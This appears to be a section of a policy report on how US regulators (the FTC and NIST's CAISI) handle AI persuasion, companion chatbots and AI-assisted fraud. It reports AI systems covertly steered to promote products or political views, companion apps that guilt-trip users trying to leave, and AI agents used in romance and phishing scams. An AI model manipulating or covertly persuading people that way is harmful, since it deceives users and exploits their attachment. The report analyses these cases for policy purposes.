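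Political campaigns have less need to hide their use of AI to persuade people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns in the US midterm elections that used AI to hold text conversations with voters. In an earlier case, described in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters in support of a liberal judge, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, but the result doesn't show whether the texts helped.

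### The arithmetic of a small shift

A one-point shift among 10 million people changes 100,000 minds if a "point" means that one person in every hundred changes sides. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, one point could also mean that everyone has become slightly warmer towards a policy and nobody has switched. Most of the laboratory results measure average agreement, but Velez and colleagues' ballot estimate counts people who change sides, so it is the better starting point here.

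Suppose a chatbot raises support for a proposal from 50% to 51% among 10 million people. Of the 5.1 million supporters, 100,000 would not have been supporters otherwise, so the chance that the chatbot made the difference for any one of them is about 2%. Civil plaintiffs usually have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused their injury, so no individual could come close to proving a case. Most wouldn't want to sue, since they now agree with the proposal.

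The total effect of a campaign is also hard to prove. Velez and colleagues had a control group and 2,566 people who completed the final survey, but the margin of error around their one-point estimate ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among 10 million people, that range covers anything from 160,000 people lost to 370,000 gained. With the same design, they would have needed about 19,000 people for a one-point effect to be two standard errors from zero. A real campaign has no control group unless its organisers choose to create one.

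The figure of 100,000 also depends on the one-point shift happening and lasting. For a texting campaign like the one in Wisconsin, a rough calculation gives a much smaller number.

| Stage | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | Everyone in the audience | 10,000,000 |
| Reply | 1%, close to the Wisconsin rate | 100,000 |
| Change sides at once | 21%, as in the open conversation about basic income | 21,000 |
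| Still on the new side months later | 15% of those, the share of the AI's effect that remained in the comparison with debaters | About 3,000 |

This estimate favors the campaign in at least one respect, because people's views on basic income are fairly easy to change. It also counts a one-word reply as a full conversation. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one AI texting firm estimates that only 10% to 20% of the people who respond go on to exchange ten or more messages. For a vote within a few days, though, decay matters less and 21,000 is the relevant figure.

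Competing messages can shrink the net effect further. If rival campaigns reached the same voters with equally good chatbots, their effects on the final count might almost cancel out. But if both campaigns manipulated people, the harm to individuals from the manipulation itself would double, with little sign of it in the result.

A small shift can still matter. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, so a company that steered its chatbot's answers could reach far more than 10 million people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

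### Why the harm suits neither body

A consumer regulator would have little to work with in the case of the Wisconsin texts. Defend Our Courts sold voters nothing. The only sale was by Convos, the firm that co-created the chatbot, to Defend Our Courts, which apparently got what it wanted. The chatbot identified itself as a virtual assistant, and it could have changed votes even if every answer it gave was accurate. The group is American and was campaigning in an American election, which is lawful. A foreign government doing the same thing in secret would at least interest the intelligence services.

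McQue reports that chatbots were giving voters wrong information about voting and recommending candidates. A chatbot that gives the wrong election date is a faulty product, and a consumer regulator could plausibly treat it as one. The regulator would have less basis for acting on a recommendation to vote for someone, because that is an opinion, even if it influences far more people.

A security institute can measure how persuasive a model is, as the British experiments show, but it is harder to say what should follow from the result, because there is no obvious score at which a model becomes too persuasive. Help with making a nerve agent is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while a persuasive model might run a disinformation campaign or help someone stick to a weight-loss plan. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people seek out persuasive tools for purposes like weight loss.

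The test also doesn't measure how many people a message reaches, which partly explains the small effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Reach depends on phone lists, advertising budgets and access to platforms, which model evaluations don't cover. Of the five questions that decide whether a body acts, the harm fails a different one for each body. It falls outside the consumer regulator's mandate because there is no trade. The security institute may accept the subject, but it has nobody to act against and no power to act.

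Regulators do better when persuasion depends on a particular trick. During the 2024 US presidential primaries, New Hampshire residents received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the episode prompted the FCC to make AI-generated voice calls illegal. The FCC already regulated phone calls, and the imitation was deceptive regardless of anyone's opinion of the candidate.

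### Companions and sales agents

Commercial persuasion is closer than political persuasion to a consumer regulator's usual work, because it involves a trader and a customer. It is also more effective in ordinary use, since the shopper has already raised the subject with the chatbot.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 keen readers choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one. Listing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference without that instruction, so the persuasion mattered more than the chat format.

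When people saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, fewer people chose a promoted book (40.7%), but they hardly ever identified which books it had promoted.

If those results carried over to 10 million shoppers, the persuasive chatbot would redirect nearly 3.9 million choices. But each shopper would lose very little, and perhaps nothing. Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep the book as everyone else. Once they learned about the promotion, the share who kept it was only about 5 percentage points lower. A consumer regulator could treat this as hidden advertising, a familiar legal category, but would struggle to put a value on the injury.

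Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, can cause much larger harm that is harder to categorize. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye. Their tactics, which included guilt and metaphors of physically holding the user back, kept people engaged. They closely fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, since they exploit the user's attachment and need not involve false statements.

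Dependence is harder to judge because some users benefit from these apps while becoming dependent on them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. It also describes users of the companion app Replika who felt intense loss when the company changed how their companion behaved. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on these apps, quotes a user who had "a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable". In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant who confided in an AI companion felt sad about doing so "because it feels like I have no one else".

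It is also unclear whether companions are unusually addictive. One trial assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. The trial was small and its participants had not sought out a companion, so it is weak evidence about the people most at risk. A regulator would probably have a stronger case against the farewell tactics, which are the company's design choice, than against dependence in general. The FTC has opened an inquiry into companion chatbots.

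### The free-speech objection

Much of the point of political speech is to change people's minds. If officials could penalise a message for being too persuasive, they would have power over the arguments most likely to remove their government from office. Voters also have an interest in hearing those arguments, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The state laws on AI-made campaign media that US courts have blocked targeted deceptive material, not persuasion as such.

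The experimental evidence strengthens the objection. In the 2025 British experiments, models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts, so a limit on persuasiveness would most restrict the form of influence that is easiest to defend. A limit on inaccuracy would be more reasonable in principle, but someone would have to judge the accuracy of thousands of contested political claims.

Most proposals would regulate the conduct around opinions and leave the opinions alone. One approach is to require disclosure of automation. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. This rule treats every candidate alike and requires no judgement about content. It may not make the messages less persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to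 weaken them, and the labels in the e-book experiment had little effect. Disclosure is still useful if the aim is to let people decide whether to keep talking.

Chatbots that millions of people already use need a different kind of disclosure, one that covers the instructions the company gives them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for a political change. The auditors could do this without deciding which answers were right, but they would probably need the company's records to distinguish a hidden campaign from an ordinary update.

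Another approach is to forbid the exploitation of people's weaknesses, as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does in some circumstances. A rule against guilt-tripping users who try to log off would not restrict anyone's opinions. A similar rule would be harder to apply to elections. The manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted include appeals to fear and guilt, and turning people against an out-group. A regulator who looked for those cues in campaign leaflets would find them on every side and would have to choose which party to pursue first.

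## Fraud infrastructure and its suppliers

A fraud ends in a payment, whereas a persuasive chatbot may leave no victim who can complain. To get paid, a fraudster usually needs services from several ordinary firms, each of which sees part of the crime. In early 2022 the association of US state attorneys general gave the FTC a list of such firms, including marketing companies, call centres, payment processors, dating websites, social media and sellers of "leads" (lists of people to contact).

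### Seven links in the chain

| Link | Usual supplier | What the supplier can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Data brokers, sellers of leads, social networks | Who bought a list, or which account looks up many strangers | What the buyer will say to them |
| Writing and translating | AI developers | The request and the text the model returns | Whether anyone received the message |
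| Cloning a voice or face | Cloning services | The uploaded sample, the script and the customer's account | Whether the speaker agreed |
| Buying adverts | Social networks, search engines | The advert, who paid for it, who clicked and who complained | What happens after the victim leaves the site |
| Holding the conversation | Messaging apps, phone companies, AI developers | How many strangers an account contacts, and sometimes the words | The payment |
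| Taking payment | Banks, card companies, gift-card sellers, cryptocurrency firms | The amount, the recipient and the customer's usual habits | The story behind the payment |
| Moving the money | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | The account holder's stated identity, and money passing through quickly | The original fraud |

AI can research targets and write phishing emails to them about as well as a skilled person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that looks people up online and writes them personalised emails containing a link, and tested it in a study of 101 volunteers. Of those sent a fully automated email, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail. The volunteers had signed up for a study, which may have made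 them less wary, and clicking a link does not mean someone would go on to send money.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering people money for trivial tasks, such as liking social media posts. The messages were in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The operators later asked the recruits to pay money themselves. OpenAI could see the requests to ChatGPT and close the accounts, but it could not see the victims' payments.

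Some of the firmest official evidence on cloned voices concerns attacks on prominent people. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors posing as senior US officials had been sending AI-generated voice messages, mainly to other officials and their contacts. Evidence from family-emergency frauds is weaker because the police seldom have a recording, as in the Hillsborough case. Fraudsters can also run a freely downloadable voice model on their own computers, so that no voice-cloning supplier sees what they do.

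When fraudsters advertise, much of the AI they use belongs to the advertising platform. Platforms use machine learning to show each advert to the people most likely to respond, a process known as ad optimisation. A fraudster who buys an advert gets this service too, so the platform may show the advert to the users most likely to fall for the fraud. The deepfake videos of Martin Lewis relied on AI both to make the videos and to find their audience.

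Holding the conversation takes the most labour, especially in romance scams, which can last for months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered AI models, including Anthropic's own Claude, to help romance scammers write their replies. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations and concludes that 87% of the work consisted of structured conversation that AI could take over. The study also included a small blind test in which volunteers chatted with either an AI agent or a human operator. Of those who chatted with the AI, 46% complied with a request, compared with 18% of those who chatted with a human. The test was too small to estimate the difference reliably, but it suggests that scam operations would lose little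 by replacing staff with software.

AI matters less once the victim agrees to pay, because the victim usually sends the money. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing more than $1 billion through bank transfers in 2025, more than through any other payment method (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). Credit cards came up in more reports than bank transfers but involved smaller sums.

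Fraudsters need accounts to receive victims' money. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated identity documents to get past checks on new customers. Large-scale laundering doesn't depend on AI, however. In 2025 FinCEN accused Huione Group, a Cambodian company, of laundering at least $4 billion in criminal proceeds since August 2021, including money from online scams.

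### What AI adds to older frauds

In comments the FTC gathered in early 2022, one woman described a caller who posed as her grandson and asked for bail money. She said such callers "sound so true and reliable". The Florida woman who lost $15,000 in 2025 heard much the same story, in what seemed to be her daughter's voice. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), Americans reported 152,696 cases of people impersonating family or friends between 2019 and 2023, with losses of about $339 million. Many of those callers probably relied on a bad phone line and a crying voice rather than AI.

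AI mainly changes the cost of each fraud attempt. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a victim paying $4,000. If each conversation costs the fraudster $50 in wages, 100 of them cost $5,000 and the scheme loses money. If software cuts the cost to $1 each, the scheme makes $3,900. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why cheaper conversations could lead fraudsters to target people they previously ignored, such as those with modest savings or those who speak a less common language.

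AI also removes some warning signs. Bank customers have long heard that bad spelling is a sign of fraud, and a familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling. The FBI regards AI-generated scams as easier to produce and harder to detect, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

Fraudsters' use of commercial chatbots can also help investigators. When a fraudster uses one to write every message, a single company holds the script, translations and account details that were previously kept in a scam centre. Potential victims can use the same tools. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as fraudsters used it to run them. This is the company's own figure, and it compares numbers of uses, not money saved or lost.

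### Losses among people aged 60 and over

Each year the FTC reports to Congress on fraud against older adults. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $600 million in 2020 and $3 billion in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. The FTC estimates that their true losses in 2025 were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. (Novak gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion.)

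The top of that range is about nine times the bottom because nobody knows how many victims don't report their losses, particularly among those who lose the most. Novak notes that losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the money reported lost. Inland News Today counts 6,769 of these reports, which works out to an average of roughly $310,000 each.

A rough calculation, which is not the FTC's own method, shows how much the estimate depends on the fewer than 7,000 reports of losses above $100,000. If victims report only one dollar in every 40 they lose, the $3 billion in reports represents $120 billion in losses, close to the FTC's upper figure. If everyone who loses more than $100,000 reports it, while other victims still report one dollar in 40, the large losses stay at $2.1 billion and the smaller ones grow from $0.9 billion to $36 billion, for a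 total of about $38 billion. Changing that one assumption lowers the estimate by about $82 billion. Reaching $13.3 billion would also require assuming that victims of smaller losses report about one dollar in 12.

The $3 billion is incomplete because only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave the person's age. If older people accounted for the same share of losses in the remaining reports, their reported losses would be about $6.5 billion, not counting losses among people who never contacted the FTC.

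None of these figures isolates AI. The FTC's report has no data on scams using AI, as Novak points out, and victims rarely know what software a fraudster used. A fraud might also use AI at only one stage, so someone would have to decide how much AI a fraud must involve to count as AI fraud.

The timing of the increase is a reason to be cautious about blaming AI. In Rijo's yearly figures, reported losses grew by 60% or more in both 2021 and 2022, then by 19% to 26% in each of the next three years. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the fastest growth came before cheap text generators were widely available. AI may still have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but we can't tell from the totals.

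The United States also lacks an agreed count of scams of any kind. The GAO recommended in April 2025 that the FTC, the FBI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopt a common definition and produce a single estimate of the number of people affected. The FBI and the FTC have raised concerns, including that agencies have different authorities and mandates.

### The Impersonation Rule

The FTC has spent five years considering whether a rule against impersonation should also cover the firms that supply impostors. In December 2021 it asked the public about scams in which fraudsters pose as a government or a business. In October 2022 it proposed a rule that would ban such impersonation and providing the "means and instrumentalities" for it, a legal term for the tools that let someone else deceive people. The proposed text did not require the supplier to know about the fraud.

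Most of the 22 comments on the supplier clause supported some form of it. Three commenters wanted the clause as written, arguing that many fraudsters work abroad, beyond the reach of US courts, but depend on American payment processors and internet providers. Many others feared that a firm could be penalized for serving a customer it had no reason to suspect, and asked for a knowledge requirement.

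The FTC left the supplier clause out of the final rule it published on 1 March 2024. The rule bans posing as a government or a business, for example in phone calls or through lookalike websites such as "rnicrosoft.com", where "rn" resembles "m". It mainly helps the FTC by giving it a faster way to recover money for victims, which a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made much harder, and by letting it seek civil penalties.

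On the same day, the FTC published a supplemental proposal with two additions. One would ban impersonating individuals, such as a grandchild or a romantic partner. The other revived the supplier clause, which would cover firms that provide goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them in an unlawful impersonation. The commissioners backed both the final rule and the new proposal 3–0, according to the FTC.

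The legal basis for the supplier clause was narrower than its wording suggests. The FTC's telemarketing rule can punish firms for assisting a fraud because Congress specifically authorised this. The law behind the Impersonation Rule has no such provision, so the FTC relied on older cases that treat a supplier as a direct offender if it passes on a false representation with reason to expect that it may deceive people. The FTC argued that Section 5 therefore already prohibited supplying the means of a fraud, and that the new clause would mainly add civil penalties. *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that the clause might reach generative-AI platforms that knowingly let fraudsters use them, but that nobody could predict how the FTC would interpret "reason to know".

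The FTC then announced in a Federal Register (2024) notice dated 26 December that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". It gave no reason in the notice. Six organisations, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several technology trade groups, had disputed the facts behind the provision, and factual disputes can lead to cross-examination at a hearing. The FTC concluded that it did not need to resolve these disputes because it was not proceeding with the provision.

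The FTC's proposed ban on impersonating individuals reached a hearing on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president, but does not seem to have gone further. The proposal would have added "Individuals" to the rule's title, but in September 2026 the FTC was still calling it the Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses. A caller who imitates a victim's friend, as in Kolkata, would therefore break Section 5 but not the Impersonation Rule, and the FTC would have to use the slower route to refunds. Consumer Reports has asked the FTC to restart work on the proposal.

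PolicyRisk's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams* (2025), an entry on a site that summarises regulations, describes a petition asking the FTC to narrow its existing impersonation rule so that it punishes impostors only if they acted knowingly. The FTC took comments on the petition until the end of February 2025.

On 24 September 2026 the FTC turned to suppliers again, asking whether it should act on platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. It did so through an advance notice, the earliest formal step towards a rule. According to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026), the notice concerned how platforms optimise adverts and did not set out specific changes. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms profit from optimising adverts "regardless of whether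 the third parties are legitimate".

Comments on the 2026 notice closed on 30 November. The original rule took 26 months to go from advance notice to final text, and at that pace a platform rule would arrive at the end of 2028. The 2024 proposal applied to any supplier that knew or should have known that its product would be used for fraud. The 2026 notice instead names search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, so a voice-cloning company would probably fall outside the resulting rule.

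### The dispute over supplier liability

Few firms that commented defended suppliers that knowingly help fraudsters, but the firms disagreed with consumer groups about what should count as knowing. The invented company from earlier in the report, which sells voice cloning to 500 criminals and asks customers only to tick a consent box, would be treated differently under the two standards.

| Standard | What the FTC would have to prove | Result for the voice-cloning company |
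|---|---|---|
| No knowledge needed | Customers used the service for an unlawful impersonation | Liable |
| Reason to know | A sensible firm in its position would have realised | Probably liable once complaints or published tests had exposed the problem |
| Knowledge or conscious avoidance | Staff knew, or suspected and chose not to look | Liable only if there is evidence that staff had suspicions |
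| Actual knowledge | Staff knew that particular customers were fraudsters | Probably not liable, because nobody checks |

The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, responded to the 2022 proposal by asking that liability cover firms that know about a fraud or consciously avoid knowing. It opposed the wider "reason to know" standard in the FTC's 2024 text, arguing that the text might oblige firms to look for misuse, add compliance costs and discourage new products that fraudsters could exploit. Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban on impersonating individuals but also objected to punishing suppliers for fraud they merely should have known about.

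The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, raised the more basic objection that under the older cases a supplier has to pass on something false, and it could not find one example of this in the FTC's record. A cloning company supplies a tool that works as advertised, and the customer later uses it to lie. If courts accepted that reading, Section 5's ban on supplying the means of a fraud would not cover most AI toolmakers. The FTC would have to argue that selling the tool without safeguards is unfair, which is the argument made in the complaint against Speechify.

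Over-blocking is a real problem, and it grows with the number of honest customers. Suppose the invented company has 100,000 customers, of whom 500 are criminals, and installs a check that catches 90% of criminals but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It catches 450 criminals and flags 1,990 honest people, more than four for every criminal. If the company closes every flagged account, those people lose a service they may need, for example because they lost their own voice to illness, but if it asks them to prove consent by reading a random sentence aloud, most lose a minute. Over-blocking is therefore a much stronger objection to rules that push suppliers to ban customers than to rules that require a reasonable check.

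The case for making platforms liable is that they earn revenue from fraudulent adverts while victims bear the losses. Suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 on adverts and takes $20,000 from victims. A $500 check by the platform would prevent the whole loss, but it would leave the platform $1,500 worse off. No single platform has much reason to make the check, especially if the advertiser can move to a rival that doesn't. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* quotes the FTC's September notice, which made this argument, as saying that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". A rule that binds every platform would remove the disadvantage of being the first to check.

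In November 2025, Reuters published evidence of such incentives from internal Meta documents, in which the company projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. Meta called the revenue estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". Even a much smaller figure would matter to the legal argument, because a firm that charges suspicious advertisers more must have identified them as suspicious.

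An example from Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that supports platform rules, shows why such rules are needed and why they are hard to write. When its staff searched Google for "passport application", the top result was an advert for Gov+, a private company, above the State Department's own advert. Google's policy is to label such adverts "Not a government website", but this one had no label. The group says that 120 of the 141 active passport couriers registered with the State Department use deceptive marketing. But registered couriers can provide a genuine service, so a platform that banned them all to avoid liability would also remove the honest ones. Applying the label consistently would be more proportionate.

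The argument for liability is strongest for the advertising platforms, because they see the advert, the payment and the complaints, earn money each time the advert runs, and use their own software to choose the audience. Cloning companies have less evidence of fraud, though they could easily ask for proof of consent. The developer of a general AI model has even less, since a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whether or not a fraudster wrote it. By that measure the FTC chose a sensible place to start in 2026, but a rule limited to platforms would do nothing about frauds that begin with a phone call. According to Novak, older victims' typical losses are much higher in those frauds than in ones that begin on social media. Other countries have put duties on firms at more than one stage of a fraud, through British rules that make banks reimburse many victims and through scam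 laws in Australia and Singapore.

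## United States: the Federal Trade Commission and the federal testing centre

American banks generally don't have to refund customers tricked by fraudsters into approving a payment, and no federal rule yet makes advertising platforms or AI toolmakers check for impostors. Federal action against a supplier therefore depends mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress adopted those words in 1938 without defining them. A centre at a different agency, the standards body NIST, tests AI models but has no power over suppliers.

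### The FTC's two tests

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company deceives if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. It also doesn't have to show that any particular customer was misled, as Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, notes in comments to the agency.

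Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994. A practice is unfair, even if it involves no false statement, when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The table applies both tests to a companion app that guilt-trips users who try to say goodbye and to a voice-cloning service that only asks users to tick a consent box.

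| Element | Companion app | Voice-cloning service |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: likely to mislead a reasonable customer | Doubtful for "I'll miss you", stronger if the company advertises the app as good for its users | Doubtful, because the service works as advertised |
| Deception: material | Probably, if the promise drew people in | Nothing false to assess |
| Unfairness: substantial injury | Hard to show unless users lost money or came to physical harm | Easy to show |
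| Unfairness: not reasonably avoidable | Disputed, since users can close the app, though dependent users and children find it harder | Easy to show, because the victims never used the service |
| Unfairness: benefits don't outweigh the injury | Probably, since a guilt trip does users little good | Depends on what a better check would cost |

The FTC would struggle to show that the companion app's "I'll miss you" is deceptive, because few adults who read it believe that the software is sad. It could more easily challenge the company's own promises. Its case is stronger when a company aims a product at children, because the FTC then considers how an ordinary child would understand the message.

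For an unfairness claim, the difficulty is instead showing injury. In a 1980 statement, the FTC said that injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety, and that emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. An extra half-hour of chat is hard to count as a financial loss or a danger to health or safety. The FTC would have a stronger case if the guilt trip led a user to pay for another month.

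Under the same 1980 statement, a small harm to many people counts as substantial, so the FTC may add up the 10,000 losses of £400 in the invented voice-cloning case.

The cloning service would argue that the fraudsters caused the losses. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi's website created and delivered cheques without properly verifying that users controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it heavily. The court held Neovi liable for unfair practices even though the users had entered the false details.

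The remaining step is to weigh costs against benefits. If the invented service made each of its 100,000 customers spend a minute reading a random sentence aloud, that would take about 1,700 hours, worth some £33,000 at £20 an hour. Criminal customers take £208 million a year, so the check would pay for itself if it stopped one fraud in 5,000. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the check and the customers who would give up, but the possible savings could easily cover both.

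The FTC's current leadership may be a bigger obstacle than precedent. In September 2024 the agency accused Rytr, an AI writing tool, of unfairly supplying the means to produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. But the dissenters had found no real victims or losses in the Rytr complaint. A case against a voice-cloning firm could rest on both, so Ferguson could support one without contradicting his dissent.

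Section 5 exempts banks, and phone companies when they carry calls, which leaves two links in the fraud chain to other regulators. The FTC usually can't fine a firm for a first breach of Section 5, only for breaking a rule or an earlier order.

### The testing centre's mandate

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. For a while the institute worked on a subject close to impersonation fraud. When the international network of institutes first met, a year later in San Francisco, one of its three topics was synthetic content, meaning text, images and audio made with AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. When the administration switched to the term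 "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial systems. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of foreign adversaries, and looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of the adversaries' systems. Its named partners are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The FTC is not among them, and the mandate does not mention fraud or persuasion by Americans.

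The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, and fraud is certainly a demonstrable risk, but these evaluations concern national security. They might cover cloned voices of senior officials, like those the FBI warned about in May 2025, but would not cover a scam call that uses a grandson's cloned voice to ask for bail money.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that included a test for political slant. It reported that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The same method could show whether an American company had steered its own chatbot toward a political view. CAISI's mandate does not forbid such a test, but nobody has told it to run one.

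| Who persuades Americans, and how | CAISSI | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| A company from an adversary country, through its own chatbot | Within the mandate | A possible deception case, but the company may be out of reach |
| A foreign government, using an American chatbot | Only if officials treat it as a national-security risk | Little to act on if the chatbot's developer has misled nobody |
| An American company that secretly steers its own chatbot | Not mentioned | A possible deception case |
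| An American campaign that texts voters with a chatbot | Not mentioned | No trade, so no case |

Other federal units used to deal with foreign governments' influence operations. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The same month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, the successor to a centre whose authority Congress had let lapse in December 2024. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

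Officials defended the cuts mainly by arguing that the units duplicated other work or had helped to censor Americans. The censorship complaint had some basis, because some of the units had passed warnings about posts to social media companies. It has much less force against model testing, which measures what a chatbot does without removing anyone's posts. After the cuts, however, a CAISI analyst who found that an American model was unusually useful for foreign propaganda would have fewer colleagues elsewhere in government to tell.

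### Companion chatbots and steered answers

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they handle the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC named Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It asked how they approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they make money from user engagement. The question about engagement is relevant to manipulative farewells, because a company that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to make leaving difficult.

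The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so any enforcement cases would have to come later. The study focuses on young people and largely leaves out adults who have become dependent on an AI companion.

The agency moved closer to addressing persuasion in July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers, and its reasoning follows the deception test. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that they design their systems to give faithful and accurate answers, and customers reasonably believe them. A company that makes its system serve a hidden goal is therefore likely to mislead its customers, though clear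 disclosure could prevent this.

The FTC describes the offending answers as "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives" (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). Another firm, Spencer Fane, points out that the FTC accepts that a system may also aim for brevity or clarity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

This theory would cover the kind of covert persuasion Velez and colleagues tested. Their experiment offers some evidence that such steering is material, because it made users less willing to keep using the chatbot. If an American company did this after advertising its chatbot as objective, the FTC would have a respectable case.

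However, the FTC's examples come from only one side of politics. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), they include a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in its factual answers. President Trump had ordered the FTC to produce the statement in December 2025. Three digital-rights groups argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that, because of these origins, the statement penalises particular opinions, and that a later administration could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

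The groups also deny that a neutral version of a chatbot exists for the FTC to protect. After training a model to predict text, a developer has to train it again to answer questions usefully, and that second stage depends on people's choices about which answers are better. "Accuracy" has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease from labelled scans, but they argue that it has none for a chatbot as a whole. The groups further object that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that its own footnotes show companies making different promises. xAI markets Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

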